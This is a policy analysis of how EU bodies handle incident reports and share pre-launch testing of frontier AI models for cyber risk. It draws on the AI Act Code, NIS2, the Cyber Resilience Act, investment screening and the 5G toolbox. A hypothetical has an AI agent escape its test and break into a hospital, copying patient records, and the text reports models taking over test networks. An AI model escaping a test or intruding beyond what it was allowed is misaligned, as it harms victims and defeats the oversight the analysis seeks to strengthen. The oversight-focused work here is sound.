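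| What triggers it | A serious incident that the model led to, or probably did | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | A flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report one month after that notification | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or one month after the notification for a severe incident |

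The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. The Act does not cover medical devices, so a flaw in an infusion pump would fall under separate legislation. A hospital whose records were stolen would probably also have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

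The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a two-day reporting deadline only for disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. A slow booking system would not meet that test, so the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach fits this case better.

The deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that checks its logs carelessly gets more time. Suppose the hospital notices the intrusion on Monday, which is day 0, and tells the software maker on Tuesday. The AI company's engineers discover what their agent did on Thursday. If everyone meets their deadlines but volunteers nothing more, this is what they know:

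| | Day 1 (Tuesday) | Day 3 (Thursday) | Day 5 (Saturday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian CSIRT | An unknown intruder has broken into a hospital | How bad the damage is and what traces the intruder left | Details of the flaw as well, but not that the intruder was an AI agent |
| ENISA | Possibly nothing yet | Someone is exploiting a flaw in the software | Details of the flaw and any available fix |
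| AI company | Nothing, or only that a test went wrong | Its agent broke into the hospital | Possibly how the agent got out |
| AI Office | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly still nothing |

The AI company's five-day deadline falls on the following Tuesday, day 8. By then the Belgian CSIRT may have spent a week looking for a human criminal. The AI company could have ended the search on Thursday by calling the hospital, and a responsible company probably would have, but the Code's incident deadlines do not require it to.

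The AI company's first report must identify the victim or affected group, describe the chain of events, and include any recommendations for the authorities. The AI Office will then know a good deal, but the Belgian CSIRT may not. Under the AI Act, "national competent authorities" are the bodies that supervise products or decide who may check them, and a CSIRT need not be one. In Germany, the report might reach the BSI because Germany happened to give that agency a role under the Act as well as in cybersecurity.

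Someone at the AI Office would therefore have to decide to pass the information on. Article 78 would probably allow a warning, but the Code sets no deadline for sending one.

### Where no report is due

If the AI Act's research exemption covers the test, the AI company may have no obligations to the AI Office. A separate rule in the Act, the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. It applies only to systems on the EU market, so it would not cover an unreleased model.

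A company could also dispute that the break-in was a "serious incident". The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition requires one of several kinds of grave harm, and a cybersecurity breach is not on the list. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The copied patient records might meet the definition as a breach of data protection rights, but it is less clear that the definition would cover an agent that looked around and left.

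There is little guidance on reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. A European Commission (2025) draft on serious incidents expressly excludes the reporting duty for these models. According to the law firm page Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives providers some leeway. A company that did not sign the Code has no fixed deadline, because the Act only requires reporting "without undue delay".

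The hospital does not have to report an intrusion that could not have caused serious disruption or damage, and it cannot report one it does not notice. If the agent tries to get in and fails, the hospital may tell the CSIRT voluntarily. Under the Code, the European Commission calls such an event a near miss. Signatories must mention in an incident report any pattern of near misses connected with a serious incident, but they do not have to report a single failed attempt separately.

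The Cyber Resilience Act requires the software maker to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. An AI agent that got out of a test is not obviously malicious, and neither is the company that was testing it, though it would be sensible to assume malice until someone identifies the intruder. If the agent got in with a stolen password, there may be no flaw to report. The maker could still have to report a severe incident if the agent ran harmful code through the software.

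### What the Commission did not know

The authorities seem to have had similar gaps in practice. In Lisbon in November 2026, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the year's incidents and had learned of some from the press. According to ECO, she also said that companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had had incidents too.

Some of the information had reached nobody in authority because the companies themselves did not have it, so faster sharing between the AI Office and security agencies would not have helped. She did not blame confidentiality or uncooperative intelligence services.

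The Code calls for signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them, so learning of an incident from a newspaper is not always a failure. A hospital could also report directly to the AI Office. It is more worrying if a company knew about an incident and did not report it, as the Commission says happened with OpenAI and RubyGems.

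Victims report incidents to national CSIRTs, so these teams might have been able to help the Commission find out which incidents had happened in Europe. But a hospital that reports an intrusion usually cannot tell that the intruder was an AI agent. Under NIS2, countries send ENISA an anonymised, aggregated summary of significant incidents only every three months, though they inform it sooner about some individual cases, especially those that affect several countries. To match an AI company's report with a hospital's, someone would have to compare dates, technical traces and victims' names, and none of these rules clearly gives anyone that job.

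### One place to report

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where organisations could file incident reports under several EU laws. A hospital, for example, could then report once instead of writing separately to the cybersecurity and data protection authorities. The proposal was part of a package to simplify digital legislation, separate from the amendments to the AI Act that passed in July 2026.

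Member states wanted to keep control of the reports. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, each country would set up its own entry point. ENISA would run only a page that helps organisations work out which rules apply and directs them to the right national entry point, and the page could not receive or store reports. The draft gives countries 30 months after the law enters into force to start using their entry points, so even a quick agreement would not produce a working system before 2029. EU leaders have asked for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026.

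The entry points would cover NIS2, data protection law, and laws on financial services, digital identity and the resilience of critical organisations. They would not cover the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act would keep its own reporting platform, although a software maker's report of a severe incident could also count as its report under NIS2.

A shared inbox also does not determine which authority must act. The Council of the EU says in the draft that creating a national entry point need not change how a country divides tasks among its authorities. If three authorities receive the same report, each may assume that another will call the hospital. The Council also wants member states to control what they share across borders, so ENISA and the Commission could still lack an overall picture even with 27 national inboxes.

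Supporters can fairly reply that an authority cannot act on a report it has not received. Automatic forwarding would also save a hospital time during a crisis. The draft would give the Commission six months to compare the definitions, thresholds and deadlines in the five laws, which might lead to simpler rules. In the Belgian case, the CSIRT and the data protection authority could both have had the hospital's report on Tuesday, but the AI company would still have sent its own report to Brussels a week later.

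## Ways to share responsibility for evaluation

Some people want to divide the work of evaluation between the AI Office and the security agencies, with neither leading alone. This division is meant to settle in advance who tests a model, who receives the result and who acts on it, which a shared reporting system would not do. They argue that the Commission's power over providers and the agencies' knowledge of attackers are each of limited use without the other.

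If two bodies each have half the responsibility, each may wait for the other to act. To avoid this, several bodies can test a model or comment on the results while one of them makes the decision and answers for it. EU countries already use a similar arrangement when a foreign company wants to buy a European one. They tried a looser arrangement for Chinese equipment in mobile networks, with less consistent results.

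### The Action Plan as a whole

The Commission's July 2026 Action Plan is the nearest thing the EU has to a common plan for frontier models and cybersecurity. The European Commission describes it as an "initial and targeted response" and lists nine key actions:

| Key action | Who does it | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| EU capacity for evaluating AI models | Commission | 2027 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
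| Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in defence | ENISA with other EU bodies | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Faster handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA with the Commission, member states and others | Last quarter of 2026 |
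| Competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws | Commission with the EU's cybersecurity competence centre and ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Access to public AI computing centres for cyber defence | Commission and member states | None |
| Training for cybersecurity staff | Commission with member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 |

The plan is a communication, which states what the Commission intends to do and is not legally binding. A hospital, for example, cannot sue ENISA if the testing platform opens late. The binding duties come from other laws, mainly the AI Act, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. The plan says member states "must" consider advanced AI in their supervisory work, but they are legally obliged to do so only as far as those laws require it.

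Most of the nine actions help defenders find and repair flaws. In the open-source campaign, for example, a power company or a national agency could sponsor a software project that critical infrastructure relies on, and lend its maintainers skilled staff or AI tools. The competition responds to the problem that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them. Because models cannot exploit flaws that everyone has patched, these actions would do some good even if the AI Office and the security agencies never communicated.

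Only the evaluation capacity would directly support the AI Office's supervision of providers, and it has the latest target date. No key action deals with passing findings between the AI Office and a security agency. The Commission calls for "structured information sharing" on AI-driven threats through existing EU networks, but does not say who should organise this or by when.

The planned working group on frontier models in defence, with ENISA, the European Defence Agency and the member states, may not fill that gap, because its stated task does not include testing commercial models before release. The group would be useful to an army that wants to put a model into its command software, but it is not among the nine key actions and has no starting date. Still, it would bring defence officials and the Commission together to discuss frontier models, so it might be a good place to negotiate rules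 for sharing test results.

### The Oxford proposal

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief, offer a way to decide how closely the AI Office should work with the British AI Security Institute. They distinguish four levels of engagement:

- In collaboration, teams from both bodies work on one problem together. They could jointly test models that are already on the market.
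- In coordination, each body adapts its work to the other's. They could agree on who evaluates which systems and how to report the results.
- In communication, they exchange information without expecting the other to change anything. The brief recommends this for incident reports, with a guide to the two bodies' different definitions.
- In separation, each works alone. The brief recommends this for tests before release that concern sensitive national security threats, because every extra recipient creates another opportunity for a leak.

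This is more useful than a general call for cooperation, since the right level of collaboration can differ from task to task. But the criteria conflict in the most important case, when a new cyberattack capability is discovered just before a launch. Thurnherr and colleagues list urgency as a reason to collaborate and sensitivity as a reason to work separately, and such a discovery is both urgent and sensitive. If the bodies work separately, the AI Office may not learn of the danger in time to persuade the provider to delay the launch.

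According to the brief, two bodies that cannot coordinate a sensitive evaluation can still align its less sensitive parts. For instance, a British tester could tell the AI Office how often a model took over a network and under what conditions, but keep the attack method secret.

When the brief came out in March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggested that the institute might lead on new testing methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office developed common evaluation frameworks and built them into regulation. That division still fits the two bodies' strengths, but it now looks riskier, because if the AI Office had relied on the institute to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, neither would have tested it.

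The hope is that other institutes can use the same framework. An arrangement with the German or French institute would avoid some of the difficulties of working with a non-EU country. For example, member states already have an agreement on protecting classified information that they exchange in the EU's interests.

### Lessons from foreign investment

Governments screen foreign investments because the buyer of a port, a chip factory or a software company might use it against the country. Under a 2019 regulation, a member state that screens such an investment notifies the Commission and the other member states. The other states can comment, and the Commission can give an opinion. The screening state must consider these views, but it makes the decision.

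The EU has adopted a replacement for its 2019 regulation on screening foreign direct investment (FDI). Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* explains that the 2019 regulation remains in force until the new one applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key Takeaways From The Commission’s Sixth Annual Report* (2026) gives the new regulation's application date as 17 January 2028.

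The new *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) keeps the same division of responsibility but makes governments more accountable. Member states have 20 days from the notification to comment and the Commission has 30 days to give its opinion, with separate deadlines if they request more information. The government handling the case must normally wait for these deadlines to pass. Within seven days of its decision taking effect, it must tell the Commission and the governments concerned how far it considered their views and explain any disagreement. Member states and the Commission must consider whether to classify their comments and opinions.

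The EU's regulation on screening foreign investment rests on its powers over trade and the internal market, and expressly leaves national security to the member states. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that market law can organise an exchange about security without taking the final decision away from them. The regulation also bears directly on AI, which is among the sensitive technologies that every member state's screening will have to cover, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

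Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) reports that national authorities handled 4,773 foreign investment screening cases under the present system in 2025, 52% more than the year before, and notified the Commission of 667 of them. The Commission closed 88% of the notified cases within 15 days and gave a formal opinion in fewer than 2%, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis. That is at most 13 opinions. Eversheds Sutherland's *FDI In Europe* (2026) reports that, of the investments governments formally screened and decided on, they approved 87% without conditions and prohibited 1%.

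Participation in the EU's screening of foreign direct investment (FDI) is uneven. Seven countries sent 84% of the notifications in 2024, according to Mondaq's *European Commission publishes fifth annual report on FDI screening in the EU*. However, Politis reports that the number of countries sending any rose from 13 in 2021 to 21 in 2025.

The figures show that governments can exchange information on hundreds of sensitive cases a year on a common timetable, but not how often the Commission changed a government's mind. The Commission gives few opinions, perhaps because its questions resolve most concerns, or because it prefers not to argue with a government about security.

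The duty to explain disagreement is probably the most useful element for AI. The roles would have to be reversed, because the Commission, not a national government, can order changes to a frontier model. Security agencies would give an opinion on a model, and the Commission would have to tell them within a few days why it did or did not follow that opinion.

The comparison with investment screening fails in other ways. As Jones Day points out, investors cannot complete a deal that needs screening until the authorities approve it, whereas providers need no approval under the AI Act to launch a model. A purchase usually has one main host country, but a model can go on sale in all 27 member states on the same day. Authorities can often assess a buyer from ownership records and intelligence about its links to a foreign government, while testers have to experiment with a model to find out what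 it can do.

### The 5G security toolbox

The EU assessed the security risks of 5G mobile networks jointly, but without a common procedure for decisions. Governments feared that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE could help Beijing spy on or disrupt the networks. In 2019 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states meet the Commission and ENISA on cybersecurity, combined the national risk assessments into one for the whole EU. In January 2020 it published a "toolbox" of measures. The most controversial was to restrict suppliers that a government considered high-risk and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of the network.

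The toolbox is not binding, so its effect depends on national law. In June 2023 the Commission reported that 24 member states had adopted or were preparing laws that let authorities assess and restrict suppliers, but only 10 had imposed restrictions. Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in 2024, and gave them until the end of 2026 to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks. Companies can also challenge national restrictions in court, as Elisa Eesti did in Estonia.

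Member states agreed on the toolbox less than a year after the Commission called for a joint approach. But six years later, the Commission still thought it needed a law to make them all apply it, and in January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

Similarly, if security agencies jointly concluded that a frontier model was dangerous, some governments would probably bar it from hospitals and ministries at once while others waited. Such uneven action would be a bigger problem for AI than for 5G. A supplier's equipment in the Swedish 5G network mainly puts Sweden at risk, so Sweden can do much to protect itself. But Sweden cannot protect itself in the same way from a criminal who uses a model sold in another country to attack a Swedish hospital.

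The concern about Huawei was mainly its relationship with the Chinese state, while the danger from a frontier model often comes from the developer's customers or from the model itself. European operators could buy 5G equipment from Ericsson or Nokia instead, but European defenders have no equally capable European replacement for Mythos.

The group that wrote the toolbox could still help, because Article 22 of the NIS2 Directive allows it to assess the security of critical supply chains for digital products and services, together with the Commission and ENISA. If many power companies came to rely on one frontier model, such an assessment could arguably cover the model. It would be less suitable for a model that criminals used but critical infrastructure operators did not.

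### Three designs for sharing an evaluation

The following designs are illustrative, but each borrows from published proposals. In all of them, the Commission keeps the power to order changes to a model. They differ in who tests the model and who learns the results.

In a joint team, AI Office engineers would test the model with specialists on loan from national security agencies, who have clearance to read classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend joint testing of released models and suggest paying researchers to rotate between the AI Office and the British institute. The closest existing example of a joint team is the German institute, which brings together a market regulator and a cybersecurity agency.

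With agency testing, a national security agency or institute tests the model under its own agreement with the provider, then sends the AI Office a summary that the Office can act on. This keeps sensitive tests separate, as the Oxford brief advises. It would also provide the formal route from evaluation to action that Wählisch says an institute needs.

With regulator testing, the AI Office commissions the tests and alerts the agencies when a model reaches a capability level they agreed on beforehand. The planned EU evaluation capacity could do some of this work, since the Commission wants it to produce early warnings. The Oxford brief also suggests that the AI Office and the British institute jointly study how to measure risks and set thresholds.

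| | Joint team | Agency testing | Regulator testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access to the model | AI Office staff and agency specialists | The agency, as far as the provider agrees | The AI Office and the evaluators it hires |
| Who sees the results | The whole team, but only cleared members see the classified parts | The agency sees everything and the AI Office sees a summary | The AI Office sees everything and the agencies see an alert |
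| Who decides what happens to the model | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Who is accountable | The Commission for the decision, each agency for what its specialists contribute | The agency for the test, the Commission for its response | The Commission for the test and the decision, the agencies for how they respond to the alert |
| Main remaining gap | Countries with nobody on the team may learn little | The AI Office cannot tell what the agency left out | Testers may overlook a threat that only intelligence services know about |

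The joint team shares information best, but its agency specialists would have two employers. An intelligence service might want to exploit a flaw the team finds, so the team would need a rule requiring it to report serious flaws to the software's maker. Some services would refuse to lend staff on that condition, though cybersecurity agencies would probably accept it.

The difficulty with agency testing is writing a summary that the AI Office can use. The office would need to know which version of the model the agency tested, whether the safeguards were on, what kind of network the model attacked, how many attempts it had and how often it succeeded. With that information, its staff could design a similar test and show their own results to the provider, even if the agency's method stayed secret.

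Agency testing also ties the AI Office to the priorities of national governments. Wählisch points out that the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and focused its mission more on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. A European government could redirect its own institute in the same way. Wählisch suggests that stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings would partly protect the German institute.

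Regulator testing depends on a good threshold for alerting agencies. A low threshold will produce so many alerts that agencies start to ignore them, while a high one will alert them too late. The exact choice may matter less for cyber risks, because capabilities can jump suddenly. For example, any threshold between the results of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the British institute's hardened network would have produced an alert at the same time. Thresholds are less useful for dangers that nobody thought to measure, so the AI Office should also be able to send an alert when its staff are worried, even if no threshold has been crossed.

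### Two weeks before a launch

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code of Practice plans to launch a new frontier model in the EU in two weeks. With safeguards off, the new model took over a hardened test network in 10 of 12 attempts, while the old model succeeded in 1 of 12. The provider has agreed to outside testing but does not want to postpone the launch.

In a joint team, AI Office and agency staff see the result on the same day. An agency specialist notices that the model often breaks in through remote access software, and she knows from a classified report that a ransomware group is looking for flaws in such products. She cannot tell her uncleared colleagues about the report, but she can suggest testing the products that European hospitals use most. Four days later the team has results that it can show the provider. The specialist also wants to warn her home agency, but the AI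 Act's confidentiality rules bind her while she works for the AI Office. The team could lose several days arguing about what she may say unless it has agreed on this beforehand.

If a national agency does the testing, its government knows the results at once and can warn the country's hospitals that evening. The AI Office has to wait for the summary, because the agency's agreement with the provider may require the provider's consent to share anything, and the agency's officials have to remove classified details. The summary might arrive with a week left. The AI Office can then question the provider and ask for access to repeat the test, but a week may not be enough to build a suitable network. Hospitals in the other 26 countries might hear nothing unless the agency or the AI Office decides to warn them.

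If the AI Office commissioned the test, it has the full results and sends an alert to a contact point in every member state within a day. The alert lists the kind of network the model can take over, the cost of an attack, the defences that slowed it down and the launch date, but doesn't explain the method. National agencies can tell operators to install overdue patches before the launch. But the evaluators, who know nothing about the ransomware group, may spend the remaining time testing the wrong software. An agency could correct this by replying with a short opinion, as governments do in investment screening.

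None of these designs specifies when to warn the public, a question Wählisch raises about the German institute. An early warning could help small companies that no agency would think to contact, but criminals would also learn from it that the model was worth stealing.

Current law allows many of these steps but leaves several to the provider's or an agency's goodwill:

| Step | Does current law allow it? |
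|---|---|
| The AI Office or an agency tests the model before launch with the provider's consent | Yes |
| The AI Office tests it before launch without consent | Lawyers disagree, because of the research exemption |
| Agency specialists join an AI Office test | Probably, but the Commission and the agencies need to agree on clearances and on what the specialists may tell their employers |
| An agency sends the AI Office a summary | Yes, if its secrecy rules and its agreement with the provider allow it |
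| The AI Office demands a summary from an agency | No. This needs a new law, and governments could still withhold information to protect essential security interests |
| The AI Office warns agencies about a dangerous capability | Probably, if it protects trade secrets and other confidential information |
| The AI Office has to send an alert within a day | Not at present. The Commission could promise this in an agreement, but an enforceable duty needs a new law |
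| The provider postpones the launch or limits it to vetted users | Yes |
| The Commission orders the provider to postpone the launch | Probably not without a new law |
| The Commission restricts the model after launch | Yes, if it meets the conditions in the AI Act |

The test results would make it harder for the provider to justify a full release under the Code, and it might well release the model to a few vetted defenders first. If it launched fully anyway, two weeks' notice would at least have given the AI Office time to prepare a request to restrict the model, or interim measures if there were grounds for them.

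Investment screening also makes the buyer wait, but none of the three designs includes a delay. The EU could amend the AI Act to make providers postpone a launch for, say, 15 days if tests showed that the model had crossed an agreed threshold. Providers would object that the Act, which does not require prior approval, would then require it, at least for the most capable models. They might also launch elsewhere first, and criminals could then use the model against Europe while European defenders were still waiting for it. The delay would therefore make more sense if providers could give vetted European defenders access in the meantime.
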